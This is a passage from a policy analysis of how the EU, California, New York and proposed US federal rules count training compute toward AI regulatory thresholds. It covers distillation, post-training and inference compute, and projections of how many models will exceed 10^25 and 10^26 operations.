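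A student can also learn from commercial models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student's score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it to only 3.43%. On MATH, a harder set, the student scored 11.25% after training on questions and answers alone, and 12% to 16% after training on the teachers' reasoning. Part of the student's gain may have come from learning how to lay out an answer, since a starting score below 1% is very low even for a small model. Still, the results suggest that a few thousand easy problems are a poor guide to what a student can do on difficult ones.

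Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this difference directly. They began with a small model that could solve arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. They trained one copy on problems of 11 to 14 steps by reinforcement learning and used it to teach another copy on the same range. They then measured how much of the teacher's improvement the student had acquired:

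share transferred = (student's score − original score) ÷ (teacher's score − original score)

The share was 93% to 96% on problems of 11 to 14 steps, but 76% to 86% on problems of 15 to 17 steps, which neither model had trained on.

The gap was wider in full-sized models. Wang and colleagues used mathematics problems to distill various teachers into Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training data, but on harder competition problems they scored 2% to 16% lower than Qwen3-8B had before distillation. Even when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which did well on the competition problems, the student ended up 3.7% below its starting level.

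Students also had trouble combining skills. Wang and colleagues used separate teachers for skills such as coding and reading long documents, then tested the students on tasks that needed both. The students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. In the coding case, the student improved on each skill separately but did about as well as the original model on programming tasks involving long documents.

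Results elsewhere are similarly uneven. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter student on 44 tasks unlike its training data. The teacher solved 20 of them. The student solved about half as many (9 in one run and 11 in another), which is substantial given that it was trained on only 37 of the teacher's solutions. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation from 14-billion- and 72-billion-parameter teachers consistently helped on 11 of 15 reasoning tasks. On the other four, including tests of formal fallacies and logical deduction, it did little or made the student worse.

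A stronger teacher may not help either. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), by contrast, found that distillation during pretraining improved predictions on unfamiliar text by up to 8.9%, compared with 4.3% on text like the training data. Even a weak teacher with 0.7 billion parameters helped on unfamiliar text. The most likely explanation for the difference from Wang and colleagues' results is that pretraining text covers many subjects, whereas their students practised on narrow sets of problems. A follow-up by Wang and colleagues supports this, since their students no longer fell below their starting level when trained with both a stronger teacher and broader data.

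These limits give a regulator only partial reassurance. A developer with broad data can reduce them, and a developer who wants one dangerous skill may not care about losing others. Getting worse at geometry does not make a student model safer if it still finds software vulnerabilities as well as its teacher. Students' difficulty with tasks that combine skills is more reassuring, because a large cyberattack requires programming, planning and keeping track of earlier steps.

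A developer can also transfer some ability without training the student. In *Artifact Distillation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a collection of problem-solving procedures in plain English, and weaker models consulted it as they worked. With the collection, the average score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, rose from 0.730 to 0.800 on four kinds of task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 outscored the larger Sonnet 4.5 on spatial problems at 60% of the cost. Because the students' parameters never changed, these gains would not appear in any measure of their training compute. The tasks all came from one benchmark and needed only a single answer, so the method may work less well on long projects.

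### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official method for counting training compute, although they do not bind developers or courts. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer that trains on non-public synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples it discards. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

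The guidelines then list compute that a developer may leave out, including the training of any "parent model(s) used in distillation" and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. They exclude the synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. In the worked example, the EU total would be 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold.

The treatment of public data could encourage a developer to publish its synthetic text. Suppose the teacher model generates all 11 trillion of the student's training tokens. If the developer keeps the text private, the total is 2.4 × 10^25 and the EU presumes systemic risk. If the developer posts the text online before training, the total under a literal reading of the guidelines falls to 2 × 10^24, although the student is the same.

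The guidelines also distinguish between copying a model's outputs and reusing its weights. A developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them. The Center for Data Innovation lists both distillation and pruning, which removes part of a trained model, as ways to inherit a larger model's behavior with less compute. A company that pruned the teacher down to 30 billion parameters would presumably have to count the full 2 × 10^26 operations, while one that distilled it into a student of the same size would count 4 × 10^24, even if the two models were equally capable.

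Counting private synthetic data can be difficult. The guidelines accept any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%. A developer that buys answers from a closed model knows how many tokens it received but usually not how many parameters the model has, so its compute estimate could easily be off by much more than 30%.

The Commission can still designate an individual distilled student model as a systemic risk, even if it falls below the threshold. Under the guidelines, the list of exclusions may also change as technology evolves.

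### What the American texts leave unclear

California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives both list the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model, but neither mentions teacher models or synthetic data.

A regulator could argue that generating private training data counts, because the lists in both texts begin with a form of "include", which normally means a list is incomplete. A developer would reply that everything on the list changes the parameters of the model in question, whereas generating text only involves running a different model. The developer's argument is somewhat better, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

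The case for counting the teacher's training is much weaker. The "original training run" most naturally means the student's own. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and produces a separate set of parameters, though a regulator might still call the student a modified version of the teacher, especially if one company made both. That argument is weaker still under the FRONTIER Act, which counts "substantial modification" where California counts material modifications. The Act defines the term as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights, and distilling a student isn't such a change.

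The bill's suspension power also suggests that the definition of a frontier model leaves out the teacher's compute. That power extends to later models trained on a suspended model's outputs, so the drafters evidently knew about distillation, but they did not include it in the definition. A student would therefore come under federal control only after its teacher had become an imminent danger.

The raise-only clause would not directly prohibit the Under Secretary from counting the teacher's compute, since the threshold would stay at 10^26. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to decide which operations count, and courts would interpret the definition for themselves. Developers would also object that the Under Secretary was extending the law to smaller models without lowering the threshold. Congress could settle the question by stating in the definition whether the teacher's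 compute counts.

### New York's deleted provision

New York briefly included distillation in its definition of a frontier model. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the student model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

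After negotiating changes with legislators, the governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amendments deleted the distillation provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The original provision covered less than it appeared to. At the price assumed earlier for SB 1047, $100 million for 10^26 operations, its $5 million threshold corresponds to 5 × 10^24 operations. The student model in the worked example would cost $2 million, so it would remain exempt. As computing became cheaper, the provision would have covered fewer student models. And because the act measured only the final training run, a developer that fine-tuned an existing open model, as DeepSeek did, might have had to count less than $1,000.

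The act's duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties, even though the result counted as a frontier model. The provision would mainly have stopped a large company from avoiding the law by releasing a smaller copy of its own model.

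Its definition of distillation was also open to dispute. It required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, so a developer whose student solved half as many unfamiliar problems as the teacher could argue that the law did not apply. The definition covered only students of a model that had itself passed the 10^26 test, so a student of a student was exempt.

New York could still restore and improve the provision. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to produce a yearly report from January 2028, including any recommended updates to the act. Those updates would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

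### When the teacher is already regulated

Defenders of the present rules can argue that student models need no separate regulation, because a student cannot do anything its teacher cannot. If the teacher is above the threshold, its developer has already had to report on it and, if the developer is large enough, assess its dangers. On this view, a small student poses no new risk, so regulating it would only add paperwork.

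This argument has some force. A student usually performs worse than its teacher, and careful tests showing that a teacher can't help make a biological weapon are good evidence that its student can't either. *PROOF-Gen* explains one reason the teacher's ability limits the student's. Developers normally keep only the teacher's successful attempts, so the student's training data contains no solutions to the problems the teacher failed.

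But a student can exceed this ceiling. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students that outperformed their teachers. A developer can also combine teachers with different strengths or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. *PROOF-Gen* uses a stronger model to solve problems on which the first model failed.

A student can also be dangerous without matching its teacher. If the teacher has far more skill than it would need to attack a hospital's computers, a student with three quarters of its ability may have enough skill too. The teacher's test results would then be a reason to examine the student rather than exempt it.

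The duties on the teacher's developer also do not cover a student model that someone else owns. In October 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance against foreign "distillation attacks" on American models (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Better defenses would make unauthorized distillation harder, but guidance alone would not require the owner of a finished student to test it for dangerous abilities.

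Even when one company owns both the teacher and the student, it may release them differently. A company that runs the teacher on its own servers can block suspicious requests and close accounts. If it publishes the student's weights, anyone can copy the model, and the company cannot withdraw it after discovering a danger.

The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A developer chooses which of the teacher's answers to train on and can leave out every refusal of a harmful request. *PROOF-Gen* found that its method could pass on a stronger model's problem-solving without that model's style of interaction, which suggests that skill and conduct are at least partly separable. But the distillation experiments described above measured skills, not refusals, so how often safeguards disappear is uncertain.

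A raise-only clause could also end the regulation of the teacher, on which this defence depends. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the teacher in the worked example, at 2 × 10^26, would no longer be a frontier model. Its developer could then release both models without a report on either.

Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total would cover too many models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model that learned grade-school arithmetic would count as a frontier model if one of its teachers had passed 10^26 operations. New York sensibly tried to avoid this by setting a minimum cost, but cost is a poor guide when distillation is so cheap. Congress could instead reuse the wording of the FRONTIER Act's suspension power and require anyone releasing a model trained in substantial part on a frontier model's outputs to repeat the teacher's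 tests for dangerous abilities. A student without those abilities would need no further regulation.

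## Post-training and inference compute

A developer can make a finished model more capable by training it further, giving it tools, or letting it work longer on each question. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act all count further training toward a model's compute total, at least when the original developer does it. None of them counts tools or inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers.

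*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on post-training improvements and sorts them into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organizes the model's work into steps), solution selection (choosing the best of several answers) and data generation. Most of the improvements raised performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

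With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning took 1% of the original compute, the official total would be 3.03 × 10^25, less than a third of the American threshold. The comparison holds only for tasks that the improvement helps with, and Davidson and colleagues found that different improvements help with different tasks. Their figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and some developers have since begun to use far more than 1% of the original compute for post-training.

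### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At two operations per parameter to write each token and six to train on it:

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens in all attempts

Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model with 500 billion parameters. If it trains once on every attempt, another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would cover about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 250 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

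Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of 1% was for typical cases. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 5% of the 2.8 million it had used for V3. The company said its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

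These figures don't form a clear trend, because they come from different companies and some measure time or money rather than operations. Chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they process it in large batches, so a share of chip-hours probably overstates the share of operations.

A larger share brings more models over a fixed threshold, provided that the law counts post-training:

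total = pretraining compute × (1 + post-training share)

If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a model exceeds 10^26 operations in total only if its pretraining took more than 9.9 × 10^25. That figure falls to 9.1 × 10^25 if post-training uses 10% as much compute as pretraining, and to 5 × 10^25 if it uses the same amount. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining would therefore leave out half the compute of a model trained the way xAI described. They argued that including post-training would make little difference to the total, which was reasonable in 2024 but is no longer true of every model.

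Their other objection was that scaling laws described the effect of pretraining compute only, so a legislature had no empirical basis for adding the two together. Researchers have since found regularities in reinforcement learning too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments to fit an S-shaped curve:

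score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, M is 10^24 operations and B is 1. It scores 50% with 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, about 75% with 10^25, and about 79% with 10^26. The increase from 10^25 to 10^26 would put any model over the American threshold but add only about five points.

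Heim and Koessler were therefore right that an operation of reinforcement learning is not equivalent to an operation of pretraining. A combined total is still the better choice for a law meant to catch dangerous models, because leaving out post-training would ignore a large amount of compute that developers use to make models more capable. Its main weakness is that it barely rises with the improvements Davidson and colleagues described, which take little compute.

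Counting post-training also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to do less of it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest in *Beyond FLOPs* that developers might stop training at a compute threshold, leaving their models more error-prone, biased and harmful than further training would have made them. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also counts toward the threshold. But if this fine-tuning uses 1% of pretraining compute, it can push a model over the threshold only if the model is already within about 1% of it.

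### Tools and agent software

A developer can connect a model to a search engine, a code interpreter or a company's files, and write agent software that lets the model act, read the result and act again. The software requires no training operations. The developer may also train the model to use the tools, and that training counts toward the compute threshold.

xAI's results for Grok 4 give an idea of the effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects, the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. A version in which several copies of the model worked in parallel with tools scored 44.4%. The training compute behind all three scores was presumably the same.

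Tools increase the compute needed for each task because the model has to read what they return. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^12 operations per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 5 × 10^14 operations, while a task in which the agent reads and writes 200,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^17, or 400 times as many. This is all inference compute, so it does not affect the legal total.

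Tools can still affect the duties of a developer whose model is already above the threshold. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives "adding a new feature" to a frontier model as an example of a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for which modifications are substantial. A regulator could use those criteria to require a new report when a company gives a frontier model control of a computer. The same upgrade to a model at 9 × 10^25 operations would not trigger any duties, because that model is below the threshold.

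Both American texts also exclude from their definitions of catastrophic risk any harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion would not apply if a frontier model planned the steps of a cyberattack that an agent program carried out. The drafters therefore considered combinations of models and software when they defined the harm, but not when they defined which models to cover.

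Davidson and colleagues warned that many actors could enhance a frontier model, which would make the enhancements hard to govern. A start-up that builds agent software around another company's model does not train a model itself, so neither American text would make it a frontier developer, no matter how much its software adds to the model's capabilities.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

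If the 500-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it uses 5 × 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many. A user can also ask for several attempts and keep the best one.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts can add. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, a set of real software bugs called SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the bugs. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

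1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on each attempt and k is the number of attempts. For a bug that the model fixes 1% of the time, 250 attempts raise the chance to about 92%. For a bug that it can't fix at all, they achieve nothing, which is one reason the overall result did not approach 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful task. Suppose the 5 × 10^25-operation model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain computer system on each attempt, and each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. A user who makes 250 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success and uses 1.25 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the model's training compute. The EU would presume systemic risk and the American texts would exempt the model, whether a user makes one attempt or 250.

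However, someone must be able to recognize the successful attempt. The software bugs came with automatic tests. When Brown and colleagues had no such check and chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but someone who asks for instructions to make a pathogen may have no quick way to tell whether they are correct. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to increase the danger from cyberattacks more than the danger from biological weapons.

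### How far inference can replace training

Andy Jones published one of the clearest measurements of the exchange in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained programs to play Hex, a board game, and varied both their training compute and how far they searched ahead before each move. For programs of equal playing strength, the two quantities followed a simple curve:

compute per move ≈ constant ÷ (training compute)^1.2

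A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much compute per move to play equally well.

If a language model followed the same curve, a developer could replace a 2 × 10^26-operation model with one that took 2 × 10^25 and spend 15 times as much on each answer. The law would then treat the model as if it were ten times smaller. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many answers the developer needs. Suppose an answer takes 10^15 operations with the larger model and 1.5 × 10^16 with the smaller one:

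break-even number of answers = (1.8 × 10^26) ÷ (1.4 × 10^16) ≈ 13 billion

A popular chatbot could produce that many answers within weeks, so its developer would be better off with the larger training run. A group that needed only a million answers would save almost all of the 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Commercial incentives therefore keep the most widely used models large but do little to stop a developer with a narrow purpose from staying below the threshold.

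The rate in Jones's curve should not be applied to language models, because Hex has fixed rules, the program can simulate every move exactly, and the largest board in the experiments was only nine cells wide. Extra training compute can also replace search only until there is no search left to remove.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how well inference compute can replace pretraining compute in language models. On competition mathematics problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra inference compute let it outperform a model 14 times larger with the same total compute. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little and additional pretraining worked better. More inference can thus make a model more reliable at something it sometimes does, but it helps little when the model lacks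 the ability altogether.

Adding inference compute to the legal total would not solve the problem. At 5 × 10^14 operations per short answer, 100 billion answers would take 5 × 10^25 operations, as many as training the example model. This use would double the model's total without changing what it could do. The compute available for a single task is a better indicator of capability, but each user can choose it after release, so a developer could not calculate it while planning the training run.

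Inference compute counts toward the total when its output is used for training. On any natural reading of the American texts, this includes the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate the same attempts for a customer would not count.

### Three rules for counting later training

California's compute total includes "material modifications" as well as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) does not define a material modification. It separately requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and leaves each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model counts as substantially modified.

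The FRONTIER Act counts substantial modifications instead, but its definition of them covers only changes in how a *frontier* model is deployed. The counting rule is supposed to determine whether a model is a frontier model, so a developer at 9 × 10^25 operations could argue that nothing it does to the model can be a substantial modification. The rule names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they should count anyway. But a developer could argue from the words "or other substantial modification" that they count only when they are substantial too. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives that argument some support, since it describes the total as the original run plus "any subsequent substantial modification" and does not list fine-tuning separately.

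The Under Secretary's criteria for substantial modifications could settle part of this, but they could do little to offset the ban on lowering the threshold, because the bill authorizes them only for modifications to models that are already frontier models.

A recital of the EU AI Act refers to training "prior to deployment", but the European Commission's guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after pretraining starts, including after release, as part of the same model. A provider whose total is below 10^25 operations must keep monitoring it and notify the Commission if later training will take it over that threshold.

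Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more operations on a larger model. It expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. Its *General FAQ* describes the limit as high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. SB 1047 instead had a fixed fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations.

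DeepSeek's results suggest that the one-third threshold is too high. V3 solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems, about half of R1's 79.8%, and the additional training for R1 took about 5% of V3's chip-hours. Another company could have made the same improvement without coming close to the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, though, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still treat such a company as a provider.

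A relative limit also grows with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU's limit for modifiers is a third of that, or 3.3 × 10^26. A company could use 3 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning, three times the American threshold, and remain below the EU's limit.

### A model that another company modifies

Suppose Company A trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and supplies the weights to Company B. Company B uses 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to make the model better at finding software vulnerabilities. The total is 6 × 10^25 operations.

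| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Presumed to have a model with systemic risk | No provider duties if it knows or can estimate A's compute; systemic-risk duties if it cannot |
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier developer through this model | Not a frontier developer through this model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not a frontier developer through this model | Not a frontier developer through this model |

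The American result is the same however the compute is counted, because even the combined total is below 10^26. If Company B's training gave the model the ability to carry out a large cyberattack, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover the model.

In the EU, Company A's model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, so A has to assess and reduce its systemic risks. Company B has used 20% of the original compute, which is below the limit of one third, so it normally does not become a provider. But if B does not know A's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. B has used three times that amount, so it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. Whether B has no provider duties or the heaviest ones can therefore depend on whether A discloses its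 training compute.

If Company B did the work on A's behalf, the work would be part of A's own model, and A would be responsible for it. If B fine-tuned the model through A's online service without receiving the weights, the Commission would decide case by case which company had modified it. Control of the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines do not specify who must test the modified model when Company B stays below the limit. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which implies that it can foresee the risks of smaller ones. But Company A may never learn what B did. The guidelines also do not specify whether the compute for successive modifications is added together. If B later used another 10^25 operations, its combined 2 × 10^25 would exceed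 a third of A's total, although neither round of training would do so alone.

The rules leave another gap when the original model is smaller. If A used 8 × 10^24 operations and B added 2.5 × 10^24, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. Under the indicative criterion, B would not be a provider because it added less than a third of A's compute. A never trained a model above the threshold. Neither company would therefore have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

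The American texts have a similar problem near 10^26. Suppose A used 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and B added 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The modified model is probably a frontier model, because both texts count later training toward the total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and B has used only about a tenth of it. B could argue that it is not a frontier developer, and A could say that its own model never crossed the threshold. If both were right, no frontier developer would have to report on the modified model under SB 53.

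A court could avoid that result by attributing the original run to B, since the technical specifications in SB 53 include that run. The FRONTIER Act makes this reading easier because its test is whether a company "has trained" a frontier model using the required compute, and it does not say that the company must have supplied all of that compute. B would reply that it modified a model and did not train one, and neither text settles the dispute.

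## Which models fall above and below the line as both trends run

Companies spend more on training every year, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Meanwhile, better methods let developers train more capable models without exceeding it. Raising the threshold reduces over-inclusion by exempting models that are large but weak by current standards, but it worsens under-inclusion by also exempting efficient models that are more capable than any the original threshold exempted.

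### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and another 22 that might have reached it. Many developers had published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organization GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 foundation models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

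The main projection for the American threshold of 10^26 is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It extends past trends in spending, chip performance and training time to estimate the largest training run of each future year, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it much as they were between 2010 and 2024. The median projection is 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls after companies finish the data centers already under construction, and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads to more developers.

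A regulator's workload could differ from these counts. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that are notable, for example because many people use or cite them, and only those with a new training run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore count as one model, but California requires a new report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The counts also include models developed worldwide, some of which American regulators might have trouble regulating.

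Public data cannot show whether the projection of 30 is accurate. In a 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3, 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4, but gave no figure for most closed models released that year. Its estimates can also change a lot. Epoch AI's 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold.

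The growth in hardware suggests that runs of 10^26 operations will become ordinary. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that, in December 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, that is about four runs of 10^26 a month. Lee expects one Microsoft site to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 47 runs of 10^26. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is also growing, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though this includes much more than training.

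### Capable models below the American threshold

The table compares some of Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on its capabilities index. "Open" means anyone can download the model's weights. The scores date from before Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
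| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Their scores differ by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, outscored the company's GPT-4.5 with less than a seventieth of the compute. All three open models in the table fall below even the EU threshold.

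These classifications are fairly secure despite the uncertain estimates. Kimi K2.5's training compute would have to be more than 17 times the estimate to reach 10^26 operations. The developer's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the original model in the series. The usual formula, which counts only the parameters used for each token in a mixture-of-experts model, gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5, by contrast, would exceed the American threshold if its true compute were just over one and a half times the estimate.

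Moonshot AI has since released a much larger model. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, but does not give the number of training tokens. To reach 10^26 operations through pretraining, the company would have needed:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Kimi K3 is probably below the American threshold. To reach it through pretraining alone, the model would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Kimi K2. Even if later reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, K3 would have needed about 80 trillion. It may exceed the EU threshold, which would take only about 16 trillion tokens to reach through pretraining alone.

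Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 67.0 for GPT-5.5, 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary Epoch index score of about 155.5 for Kimi K3, which placed it four to five and a half months behind the American leaders. The analyst also noticed that none of Moonshot AI's 35 published benchmarks covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, so they are weak evidence about the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

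Other comparisons also put open models only months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the U.S. government's AI testing center had judged DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in April. On an index from Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open models scored 54 in April and GPT-5.5 scored 60, a gap of six points, compared with about 13 a year earlier.

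Limited access to chips was one reason for this efficiency. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said, according to Fortune (2026). American companies also benefit from the results. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent, Composer 2.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A company with plenty of chips may also train a better model with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI currently estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher on the index.

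Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, because the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the developer could match that model by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. These figures are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

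OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, experimental compute and specially prepared data while competitors were releasing better coding models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the growth of earlier GPT models.

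If the estimates are right, GPT-4.5 would be a frontier model under the compute definition in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but GPT-5 would not. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but neither text would require it to report on a new model like GPT-5. The result could change if a court counted any compute that a larger model used to generate training data for GPT-5. Epoch AI mentions that this might have happened with models of this kind.

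Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because post-training compute, though it started low, was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Further improvement would then require larger training runs again. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 operations for leading models in late 2026 is consistent with that prediction. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that the leading companies will stay below 10^26, but stronger evidence that a change in methods can suddenly put one of the world's best models below a threshold that its weaker predecessor exceeded.

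### Two years at 10^26, or at 10^27

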